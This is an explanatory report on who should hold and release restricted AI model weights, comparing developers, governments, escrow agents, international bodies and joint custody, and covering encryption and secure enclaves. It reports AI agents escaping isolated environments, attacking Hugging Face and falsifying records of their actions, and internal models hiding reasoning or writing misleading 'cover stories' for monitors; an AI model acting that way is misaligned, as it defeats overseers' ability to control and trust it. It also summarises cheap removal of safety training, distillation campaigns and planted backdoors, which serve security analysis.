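# Who should hold and release restricted AI model weights and research

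## What is being restricted, and why possession matters

Developers of AI models keep some of their work unpublished because of the harm it could enable. The main example is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so if the weights are withheld, someone must keep them secure and decide who may use the model, when and on what terms. The same applies to withheld code, data and research results, such as the weaknesses in widely used cryptography that the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 without publishing their methods.

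### What the holder of a weights file can do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting weights can fit on a hard drive. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. They take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes in a rougher version at one byte each. Running the model takes more equipment. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum at eight Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips that then cost about $25,000 apiece, for the rougher version, and twelve for the full version with the longest inputs it accepts. The chips alone would therefore cost between $200,000 and $300,000, though a holder can rent them instead. Running a restricted model may cost a good deal more, but it would have to cost enormously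 more to deter a government or a large company.

A holder with the file and the chips can run the model on any request without anyone else keeping a record, and can copy it for others. The holder can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples so that it does some task better or behaves differently. People fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as legal drafting or work in a language the developer neglected, but the same procedure can also remove safeguards.

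Some safeguards are filters outside the model that block harmful requests and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls these trivial for a holder of the weights to disable. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, which are trained to make the model refuse harmful requests, and these take only a little work to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) collects the experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues did the same kind of damage with roughly a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training by accident.

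Since Llama 2 came out in 2023, developers have tried to build models that resist tampering. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks promising. Bengio and colleagues report that it can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a good defence can only make removing them harder.

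Still, removing a refusal exposes only what the model knows or can learn with little further training. OpenAI tested for this when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model for harm and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. If that result is right, it matters fairly little if a stranger has those weights. The case for custody rests on models that would exceed such thresholds after the same kind of fine-tuning.

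### Hosted access and open weights

Most people who use a strong model never hold it. They have hosted access, which means that they type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and the holder's servers run the model and return the answer. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model on those servers without giving them the file. With open weights, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that "open source" is a stricter term because it implies that the developer also publishes the training code and data, which many "open" releases leave out.

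A model's host can monitor requests for patterns of abuse, limit how fast a customer sends them, and revoke an account and investigate what the customer did with it. It can also update the model or its filters for every user at once, or withdraw the model altogether. Toh and Jain count all of these controls as lost over any copy that is downloaded. The developer of an open model may publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA reaches the same view: the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", so an organisation that runs an open model may have to supply its own.

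Users can also bypass the safeguards on hosted models. Some get past a model's refusals with cleverly worded requests, called jailbreaks, and Zhan and colleagues removed protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning interface. But the host has a chance to notice and respond.

The controls mostly burden people who mean no harm. Open weights let users keep sensitive data on their own machines, let outside researchers study a model closely, and spread capability beyond a few companies. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), keeping some models closed might significantly hinder open science or concentrate large amounts of power. Giving restricted weights to a custodian concentrates power in this way, so deciding to restrict a model includes deciding who should hold its weights.

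### The restricted artefacts

Training and testing a model produce several things besides the finished weights that a developer may want to keep back.

| Artefact | What it is | What possession gives |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The weights of the finished model | The ability to run, copy and modify the model |
| Training checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved at intervals during training | A working earlier version, or a point from which to resume training |
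| Versions with fewer safeguards | Weights without some or all of the trained refusals, which developers use to measure what a model can do | Dangerous capabilities with no need to strip anything out |
| Training code and methods | The software, settings and know-how behind a model | A shorter route to an equivalent model, for someone with chips and data |
| Dangerous evaluation data | Questions, answers and tasks that test for hazardous knowledge, for example in biology | The hazardous information itself, or the means to train a model on it |
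| Findings produced by models | Results such as flaws in software or attacks on a cipher | Direct use, often without any model |

Securing only the final weights would leave out some of the items most useful to a thief, such as a checkpoint from before safety training or a version the developer altered for testing, which already lack refusals. Research findings are also difficult to restrict, because a mathematical attack may fit on a few pages, needs no data centre, and stays in the memory of everyone who has read it.

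### Why a restriction is hard to keep

Copying a weights file costs almost nothing, produces an exact duplicate and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not know that a theft has happened. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. A year later the Financial Times cited assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic were still vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The Israeli outlet ynet noted in its Hebrew article *חשש בארה"ב* that the Financial Times had no evidence of Chinese hackers actually taking either company's models. The lack of a confirmed theft is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be for a physical object, whose absence would be noticed. A custodian also has to protect every copy, including the backups, because a thief needs only one.

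A developer cannot take back model weights after publishing them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model's listing. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person will look for a copy elsewhere.

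This asymmetry favours caution at the moment of release, because a developer who waits can still publish later but cannot undo publication. Waiting also has a downside, since researchers and firms permanently lose the time they could have spent using the model.

Keeping the weights permanently locked would solve most of these problems but make the model useless. Chips need the weights in usable form to answer a request, so a custodian must unlock them on every machine that serves the model. Protecting them at that stage is harder than encrypting them in storage. Some designs focus on the moment of unlocking. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one from the company OPAQUE, whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. A thief also needs hardware to run the model, but the figures for Llama suggest that this mainly hinders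 individuals and small groups.

### Distillation and rediscovery

A model's capabilities can also spread without anyone copying its weights. In distillation, a developer writes a large number of prompts, collects the answers of one model (the teacher), and trains another (the student) to produce similar ones. The student ends up with its own weights, often far fewer than the teacher's. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did this with its R1 model, and Solaiman and colleagues note that one of the resulting versions is small enough for a personal computer. Distillation requires only hosted access to the teacher, not its weights.

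On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China. It said the laboratories used resellers, whose networks of accounts spread the traffic across Anthropic's own interface and other companies' clouds and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction with ordinary customers' requests.

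Anthropic says the prompts targeted Claude's strongest abilities, chiefly coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. Some were requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes good training material. Others were requests to grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training the student model. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress and reported that nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

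This is one party's accusation against its competitors. Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, and used the same post to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Anthropic claimed that the laboratories' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on extraction from American models, but gave no test of this. The number of exchanges does not measure how much the student models learned, and DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 per cent of them. The allegation better supports the narrower claim that a host can keep a model's weights secure and still lose control of some of its capabilities. Monitoring caught the campaigns only after millions of exchanges, though no developer could have caught them at all if the laboratories had been using downloaded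 copies.

According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, which argues for more American open weights, the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they worry about distillation.

Custody cannot stop a rival from making the same discovery independently. OpenAI and Anthropic found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, which makes it more likely that a third laboratory could find them too, and developers of open models have trailed those of closed models by less than a year. Restricting an artefact therefore delays rivals for a period the custodian does not know.

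### Owner, custodian, release authority and user

Talk of who "has" a model conflates four roles. The owner holds the legal rights to the model. The custodian controls it physically or cryptographically, by running the machines or keeping the keys. The release authority has the right to let others have or use it. The user applies it to tasks. A company that runs its own model in its own data centre and chooses its subscribers fills the first three roles, which makes the differences easy to miss.

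Different organizations can own a model, hold its weights, approve access to it and use it. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains and owns a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A cloud company stores the encrypted weights, controls the key and runs the model on its servers. The law requires a national agency to approve each new group of users. Once approved, an electricity company uses the model to check the software that runs its grid.

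If the laboratory goes bankrupt and another firm buys its rights, the buyer owns a model that it cannot run without the cloud company's cooperation and cannot offer to new users until the agency agrees. If the agency withdraws the electricity company's approval, the cloud company has to cut off access. A cloud company employee who copied the key and the file could run the model without anyone's permission, and the owner and the agency could then enforce their rights and powers over that copy only if they found it. The electricity company never receives the file, so it cannot leak it, though it could save the model's answers and train another model on them.

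The release authority does not have to be a government agency. Toh and Jain describe three ways to decide which level of access a model should have: developers decide under their own published frameworks, as they do now; regulators set thresholds in law; or an independent evaluation body certifies the decision, the option Toh and Jain prefer. None of these bodies has to hold the weights to decide.

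Open release removes the separation between these roles. Everyone who downloads the file becomes a custodian and a potential user, and in practice a release authority, since they can pass it on. The developer keeps its ownership and its rights under the licence, but it can't switch off copies that other people hold. Meta's licence for its open models prohibited military use, yet Özcan and colleagues report an allegation that the models were used for Chinese military purposes. Meta had no means of disabling those copies.

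## Who could hold restricted weights

A developer is the first custodian of its model's weights because training leaves them on machines it owns or rents. An independent escrow agent or nonprofit, a national government, an international body, or several parties acting together could hold the weights afterwards, but each would have to receive a copy. The developer would remain a custodian too unless it deleted its own copy or lost the ability to unlock it.

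The same tests apply to all of them. Can the custodian keep out the hackers of a well-funded state and catch an employee who copies the file? Can it tell how dangerous the model is? Does it profit from releasing the model, or from keeping it to itself? Could a government or an investor force its hand? Can anyone find out what it did, and replace it? And if it fails anyway, how bad is the result? Roughly, the candidates compare like this:

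| Test | Developer | Escrow agent or nonprofit | National government | International body | Several parties jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights | Skilled staff, but many working copies | Good if the copy stays offline; small budget | Guards, clearances and classified networks; a prime target for spies | Only as good as the host country and the staff members send | Strong for a stored copy, weaker for a running one |
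| Judging the danger | Best informed | Has to hire or borrow expertise | Uneven; knows more about foreign threats | Depends on experts from member states | Good if the parties share their results |
| Conflicts of interest | Sales, share price, its own research | Fees or donors | Military and intelligence uses | Rivalry among members | Rivals may gain by blocking each other |
| Exposure to coercion | High, from its home government | High, from courts and its home government | Low from companies, high from its own leaders | Host country and largest members | Lower if the parties are in different countries |
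| Accountability | Board, investors and some law | Mostly a contract | Courts and legislature, weakened by secrecy | Member states, far from the public | Each party can blame the others |
| Damage if it fails | Theft, or harm from its own use | Theft of an extra copy | Abuse of state power, or theft | Theft and a broken agreement | Deadlock, or collusion |

### The developer

A model's developer knows it best. The developer's staff trained it, and they have the chips to test it and the logs of what it has done. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that the hacking abilities of its Mythos model made a general release irresponsible. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it let selected companies use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Dean Ball notes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined, which suggests that they took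 the danger seriously. Others thought the limited release was a publicity stunt, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The sceptics could not easily check, because only Anthropic could give them access to the model.

The developer also has a financial reason to find its own model safe, because it recovers the cost of training by selling access. But it may have reasons to hold a model back, since exclusive use of the strongest system helps its own researchers and a reputation for dangerous power can be good advertising. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind a decision.

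Some people inside the companies share this worry. In November 2026, Madison Mills reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates described models that were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also told her they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

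IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that Axios did not name the employees, so it is hard to know how common their view was. Alarmed employees also have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. But neither company clearly denied the employees' concerns. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

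Anthropic's chief executive said, in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Losing six weeks is a serious setback in a close race, so this is some evidence that a company can choose caution over speed. The timing was also sensible, because a developer can improve its security most easily before there are any weights to steal. But Anthropic chose this delay voluntarily, and a company under more financial pressure could decide differently. IBTimes UK noted that on the day the Axios article appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price for the first time in premarket trading. The article may not have caused the fall, but investors in a listed company probably care whether it can sell its best model.

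### Why a developer is not a passive custodian

A developer that withholds a model from the public usually keeps running it, so secure storage is not the only concern in deciding who should hold the weights. Mills mentions an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

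Unreleased models also caused some of the worst accidents of 2026. Robert Trager (2026), in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that zougla.gr published in Greek, recounts the attack on Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the company's isolated environments. They took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure, set up a message board to plan the attack, broke into Hugging Face and stole private information. They also found ways to falsify the records of their actions. Even a perfect restriction on release would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI held the weights and was running the model itself.

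Internal use also makes the custodian's judgement less reliable. Developers have monitored models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning, or wrote a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If that is right, the developer may overestimate how well it understands the model, though it still knows more about it than anyone else does.

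Holding the weights also gives the company an advantage. Some people who spoke to Axios favoured keeping the most capable models inside the leading companies, which would sell selected products in areas such as science and mathematics. This would keep the weights away from criminals, but it would also give a few firms sole use of systems that no customer, competitor or public body could match. The Mint editorial *America should not imprison frontier AI* argues that if regulators held back several generations of models like Mythos, the few people with access would acquire great power, and the eventual release would bring a sudden jump in capability that society would have no time to adapt to.

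A custodian that never runs the weights cannot test the model or use it to repair software that similar models will soon be able to attack. A custodian therefore needs rules about its own use of the model, which a promise not to release the weights does not cover. These include rules about which staff may run the model, what tools and network connections the model gets, and who outside the team reads the logs.

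### A national government

Governments already guard nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, and the US government has already held the weights of a leading commercial model. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, announced that it would move its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and run OpenAI models on it. Under the agreement described in OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another model of the same series for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia to share. On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado, which has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, was running o3. The planned work included studies of how plutonium ages and of safeguards against biological threats.

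Los Alamos did not explain in its announcement how the weights reached the machine. *The classified frontier*, cobazpost's repost of a newsletter, says an OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases in May 2025, accompanied by armed security officers. That is plausible for a network cut off from the internet. Los Alamos also did not say whether OpenAI could update its model there or take it back.

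The transfer shows that a government can run a company's leading model on government machines without nationalising the company. It is weaker evidence about the custody of restricted models. OpenAI was already selling access to o3, so the secret setting protected the laboratory's work more than it protected the public from the model. OpenAI also kept its own copy of the weights, so Los Alamos became an additional site to guard, and the laboratory gained no say over who else could use o3. The term "government custody" fits only loosely, since a contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the Department of Energy.

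A classified network is probably harder to break into than a company's. But Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* cites General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as confirming that Mythos got into nearly all of what he called "our classified systems" within hours. The essay is advocacy and gives no details of the test, so it is hard to know whether an attacker starting from outside could have done the same. Even on a cautious reading, a government could not assume its existing networks are fit to hold models with these abilities.

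The US government also had trouble judging what it might be asked to hold. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in June 2026 that he knew nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. In *What Should Be Done*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional with a note that it did not represent OpenAI's views, he wrote that senior officials had dismissed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of his hiring. The center is the government's main office for testing models, and the dismissed head had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Ball expected officials who lacked a safety standard to refuse every request for a general release.

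That describes one administration in one difficult month, and a government can hire people. But Ball's earlier article raises a longer-term problem. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at leading laboratories, and a secret government project might be unable to employ them. Ball was arguing against nationalisation, and a government that only stored weights would need far fewer researchers, but one that also ran and tested them would have to compete for the same people.

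The main objection to government custody, though, is that it could give even a competent government too much power. States have always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, analysts and clerks, who can refuse an order or tell a newspaper about it. If a model can do much of their work, whoever commands the model needs fewer of them. If the state also has the only copy, nobody outside it can use an equal system to resist or even to check what it is doing. Secrecy, which is part of the case for government custody, would make abuse harder to notice.

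A dispute in 2026 lends the objection some support. War on the Rocks reports that in March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the government could use its models. According to RUSI, the limits concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The episode shows that a private custodian is vulnerable to pressure from its own government. But Anthropic could refuse, and its refusal made the disagreement public. The Pentagon would not have needed the company's agreement if it had held the weights and the means to run them.

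People who worry more about security reply that power will be concentrated whatever happens, and that it is better held by a government voters can remove than by a company they can't. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes their fear that very capable AI in everyone's pocket would erode the state's monopoly on violence and strengthen its enemies. It gives equal space to those who find government's urge to control new technology illiberal and dangerous. Companies may also be unable to keep the weights private. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that China is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to them than the US government has. He offers no direct evidence of a theft. But if companies cannot keep out foreign spies, other states can get the weights even if the companies' own government is not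 allowed to hold them.

This reply is a convincing argument for governments protecting the weights, but less so for governments holding them. A state can vet staff, share intelligence about hackers, test a company's defences and punish thieves without having a copy of the model or a key to it. Government possession would make more sense if companies could not reach the necessary level of security even with that help, or if a model were so dangerous that nobody should run it commercially.

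Elections and courts, which are supposed to make governments more accountable than companies, work poorly as checks when officials act through private letters and negotiation. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that the US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 and lifted both restrictions within weeks through informal talks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A government custodian of restricted weights would have the same weaknesses if it had no statutory basis.

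Other governments would react as well. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider that rival states might come to see American AI as a severe threat and take extreme preventive action against it. They argue that rivals' fear could be dangerous even if AI could never give the United States the advantage they fear. They suggest that the country could try to demonstrate that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Moving the strongest models into a nuclear weapons laboratory would presumably make that harder, since rivals could not see how the laboratory was using them.

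### An escrow agent or nonprofit

Software escrow solves a more ordinary problem. A hospital or bank depends on a program, but the supplier keeps the source code, the human-readable text that programmers need in order to repair or change it. If the supplier goes out of business, the customer is stuck. The usual arrangement works as follows:

1. The supplier, the customer and an escrow agent sign a contract that lists what the supplier must deposit and when the agent must hand it over.
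2. The supplier deposits the source code with instructions for turning it into a working program, and sends a new deposit after each major update.
3. The agent checks the deposit. A basic check confirms that the files are complete and readable. A thorough one involves building the program from the source code and comparing it with the version the customer uses.
4. The agent stores the files and otherwise leaves them alone.
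5. If the supplier becomes insolvent or stops maintaining the program, the customer asks for the deposit. The agent notifies the supplier, who has a fixed period in which to object, and an arbitrator or court settles any dispute.
6. The agent gives the customer a copy, usually under a licence that allows the customer only to keep its own system running.

A software escrow agent doesn't need to be powerful or especially wise, because the supplier's insolvency, which triggers release, is public record, few people other than the customer want the files, and a leak would mostly hurt the supplier. These conditions change when the deposit is a frontier model.

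Escrow creates another copy of the weights. That is the purpose of source code escrow, but each copy of restricted weights is another target for theft, and developers release new versions often enough that the escrow agent would soon have several. Encryption helps if the agent holds the file and someone else holds the key, though the parties then have to agree on who keeps the key. An ordinary escrow contract can ensure that someone else will have the weights later, but it wouldn't restrain the developer in the meantime, because the developer needs its own working copy to serve customers.

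The recipient also needs somewhere to run the model. A programmer can build most software on an ordinary computer, but a frontier model needs a set of data-centre chips, and many more to serve a large number of people. The weights are of little use without the software that loads them, the settings, and the program that converts text into the units the model processes. An escrow contract would have to cover all of these, and either reserve computing power in advance or name a recipient that has its own. Los Alamos could use o3 because it already had the Venado supercomputer.

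Checking the deposit is the hardest part. The agent can prove that nobody has altered a file since the deposit by computing its digital fingerprint, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes. But the fingerprint can't prove that the developer deposited the right model. To check that, the agent would have to unlock the weights, run them on a large set of prompts, and compare the answers with those of the model the developer uses. This would require chips and specialist staff, and the agent would hold a dangerous model in usable form, which a passive vault was meant to avoid. The comparison could still miss a difference that appears only on rare prompts. A developer that wanted to cheat could deposit a slightly weaker version, or one trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase.

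The condition for release is also less clear. An agent can confirm that a company is bankrupt, but experts disagree about when a model is safe to share. The contract could leave that judgement to a court, a regulator or a panel of scientists. This might work well, but the agent would then do little more than store the weights.

A nonprofit could provide both storage and expertise, and would have no shareholders pressing for a release. Holding a company's weights differs from controlling the company, as some nonprofits do. The nonprofit's independence would depend on who funded it and who gave it access to models. RUSI notes that independent evaluators have begun to work more closely with national security bodies, which may improve their tests but could make them less independent of governments. A small organisation would also struggle to resist a court order, and could never pay for the damage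 if someone stole a frontier model from it.

There is no well-known example of an independent escrow agent or nonprofit holding a frontier developer's restricted weights, but escrow contracts are private, so one may exist unannounced. For now the idea rests on an analogy with escrow for ordinary software, and it looks most useful for preserving a model if its developer collapses.

### An international body

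An international custodian might calm the fears that Patell and Guest describe, because no single country would control the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, provides a precedent. It owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. But the agency knows how much uranium it has, and its stock shrinks when it supplies some, whereas a member state that received a copy of some weights could make a thousand more. Minval Politika's Russian digest of a *Foreign Affairs* article adds that states built nuclear weapons and still control them, while private companies with strong commercial motives develop most AI.

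Perhaps for these reasons, proposals for international control have focused on supervising custodians. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national rules, backed by an agreement on advanced chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty covering models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of those models and of their developers' information security, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Developers would still hold the weights under such a treaty.

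Some proposals go further and aim to prevent the most dangerous models from being built. They include *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It. The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency to verify compliance. The agency would have a technical secretariat, an executive council, and a conference of all member states that sets policy and elects the council. If such a treaty succeeded, there would be fewer dangerous weights to hold. Trager doubts that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of development any time soon, and recommends a new body that sets international standards. Such a body could write rules for secure custody without storing any weights itself.

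International custody would follow more naturally from joint development. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) wrote a memo on multinational AI development, and Belfield considers a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. A partnership that trained a model would already hold the weights, so nobody would have to persuade a company to surrender them. The members would still have to choose a country for the data centre. That country's police could enter the building and its utilities could cut off the power, even if the agreement gave all members equal control.

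Members would also expect to use the model. ICT4Peace (2026) argues that most countries will not back binding rules on extreme risks unless the deal also gives them access to the models, because so few of them have leading developers. If the custodian gave each member a copy, there would be many custodians, some of them poorly secured. Hosted access from a shared site would be safer, but members would have to trust the host not to cut them off. RUSI notes that when the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models in June 2026, the company suspended all its customers to comply, and allied countries saw how quickly they could lose access.

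On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the newest intergovernmental AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, China's main contribution is its large collection of open-weight models, which the organisation is meant to distribute abroad. The organisation may one day ration access to Chinese AI, as the article warns, but weights that anyone can download don't need a custodian. Countries that feel shut out of a restricted model can use open ones instead, which makes an international custodian less attractive to join and less effective if it exists.

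### Several parties jointly

Under joint custody, a developer, a government office and a foreign research institute might each hold part of a key, and a minimum number of them would have to agree to unlock the weights. An employee who wanted to steal the weights, or a president who wanted sole control, would then have to persuade or coerce enough of the others. The protection depends on choosing independent parties. Three American companies would be a poor choice, since the same government could give all three the same order.

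Rival developers would have conflicts of interest if they held restricted weights together. Each would gain if the group kept a competitor's model restricted, and each would learn something about the competitor's work by reviewing it. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals about what to sell. The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading American laboratories have asked Congress for legal protection to cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Protection for sharing warnings about hackers is fairly easy to justify, but letting the same companies decide together when each may release a product would be harder to justify because the arrangement could easily become a cartel.

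Joint control can also be too slow. If one party disappears or refuses to answer, the others may be unable to unlock a model they urgently need, for example to repair a flaw in hospital software. Requiring fewer parties to approve makes this less likely but makes collusion easier. When something goes wrong, each party can deflect blame by pointing out that the others also consented, so the agreement would have to record who approved what.

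The deeper limit on joint control is that someone has to operate the machines. Once the parties have unlocked the weights, whoever runs the data centre has a working model, and the other parties' keys give them little control over it. Joint control therefore suits occasional decisions better than daily use. A developer could go on running its own model but need outside consent to copy the weights to a new site, open the model to a new group of users, or give it wider powers inside the company. The people who understand the model best would keep working on it, but they could no longer make the most consequential decisions alone. This arrangement requires no new vault or international treaty, but it does require some way to stop the operator from going ahead without consent, or at least to make sure the others find out.

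## How weights are held and unlocked

A custodian's rules offer little protection if one employee can copy the weights and leave. Cryptography and specialised chips can help enforce the rules.

### From storage to use

A custodian encrypts stored weights with a key, usually a random number 256 bits (32 bytes) long. Anyone who copies the encrypted file without the key gets nothing usable. The custodian then has to guard only the key instead of several hundred gigabytes of weights, which is much easier. But the key is also far easier to smuggle out, because an employee could write it on a scrap of paper.

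For this reason, custodians try to keep anyone from seeing the key. They can store it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts internally. In a common arrangement, the module holds a master key, which encrypts the key to the weights. When a machine requests the weights, the module checks the machine's permissions, decrypts the key to the weights and records the event. Losing the master key would make every file that depends on it useless, so the custodian has to back up the keys as well as the weights.

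Encrypted weights that have already leaked are a longer-term worry because a spy could keep them in the hope of decrypting them later. ProtoThema describes the fear that foreign intelligence services are already collecting other encrypted data for this purpose. American officials said in December 2026 that the AI companies' undisclosed findings posed no immediate or widespread risk to encryption. Most models lose value as newer ones overtake them, but a model that can help someone design a pathogen would stay dangerous for longer.

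Encryption hides the weights but does not show that they are the right ones. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to check a file's cryptographic signature before testing the model, because testing shows only how a model behaves. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models, and the altered model disclosed a project's credentials when triggered. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A custodian that takes a model out of storage after a year should therefore check the signature first. As with an escrow deposit, this proves only that nobody has altered the file since it was signed.

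Custodians also need to limit who can reach the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends reducing the number of people at a developer who can access the weights on their own. Researchers would instead use an interface to start training runs or experiments and receive the results without handling the file, and the security team could concentrate on hardening that interface. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, although the speaker expected them to move the weights into data centres.

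The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, has proposed a much stricter design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, isolated "weight enclaves" would contain every machine that needs direct access to the weights. Only signed code that had passed testing could run there, critical operations would need two people's approval, and a physical constraint would limit how fast data could leave.

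The speed limit works because weights are far larger than answers. At a hypothetical limit of 100 kilobytes a second, copying out the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 94 days, while the same connection could carry thousands of words of answers every second. The limit would do little against distillation, which needs only the answers. It would also inconvenience the developer, because each enclave would have to fit in one building and staff would have to carry larger transfers between buildings on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several sites might become infeasible.

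An administrator with enough control of an ordinary server can read the weights from memory while a chip is using them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends confidential computing, which protects data during processing as well as in storage and on the network. The agenda recommends the same protection for fine-tuning and other late stages of training.

Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent AI chips. The main processor encrypts the memory with keys that the server's operating system never has, and NVIDIA extends the protected area to its AI chips and encrypts the links to and between them. A cloud company can then run the server without being able to read the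 weights, at least through its own software. The slowdown is fairly small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts it at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion.

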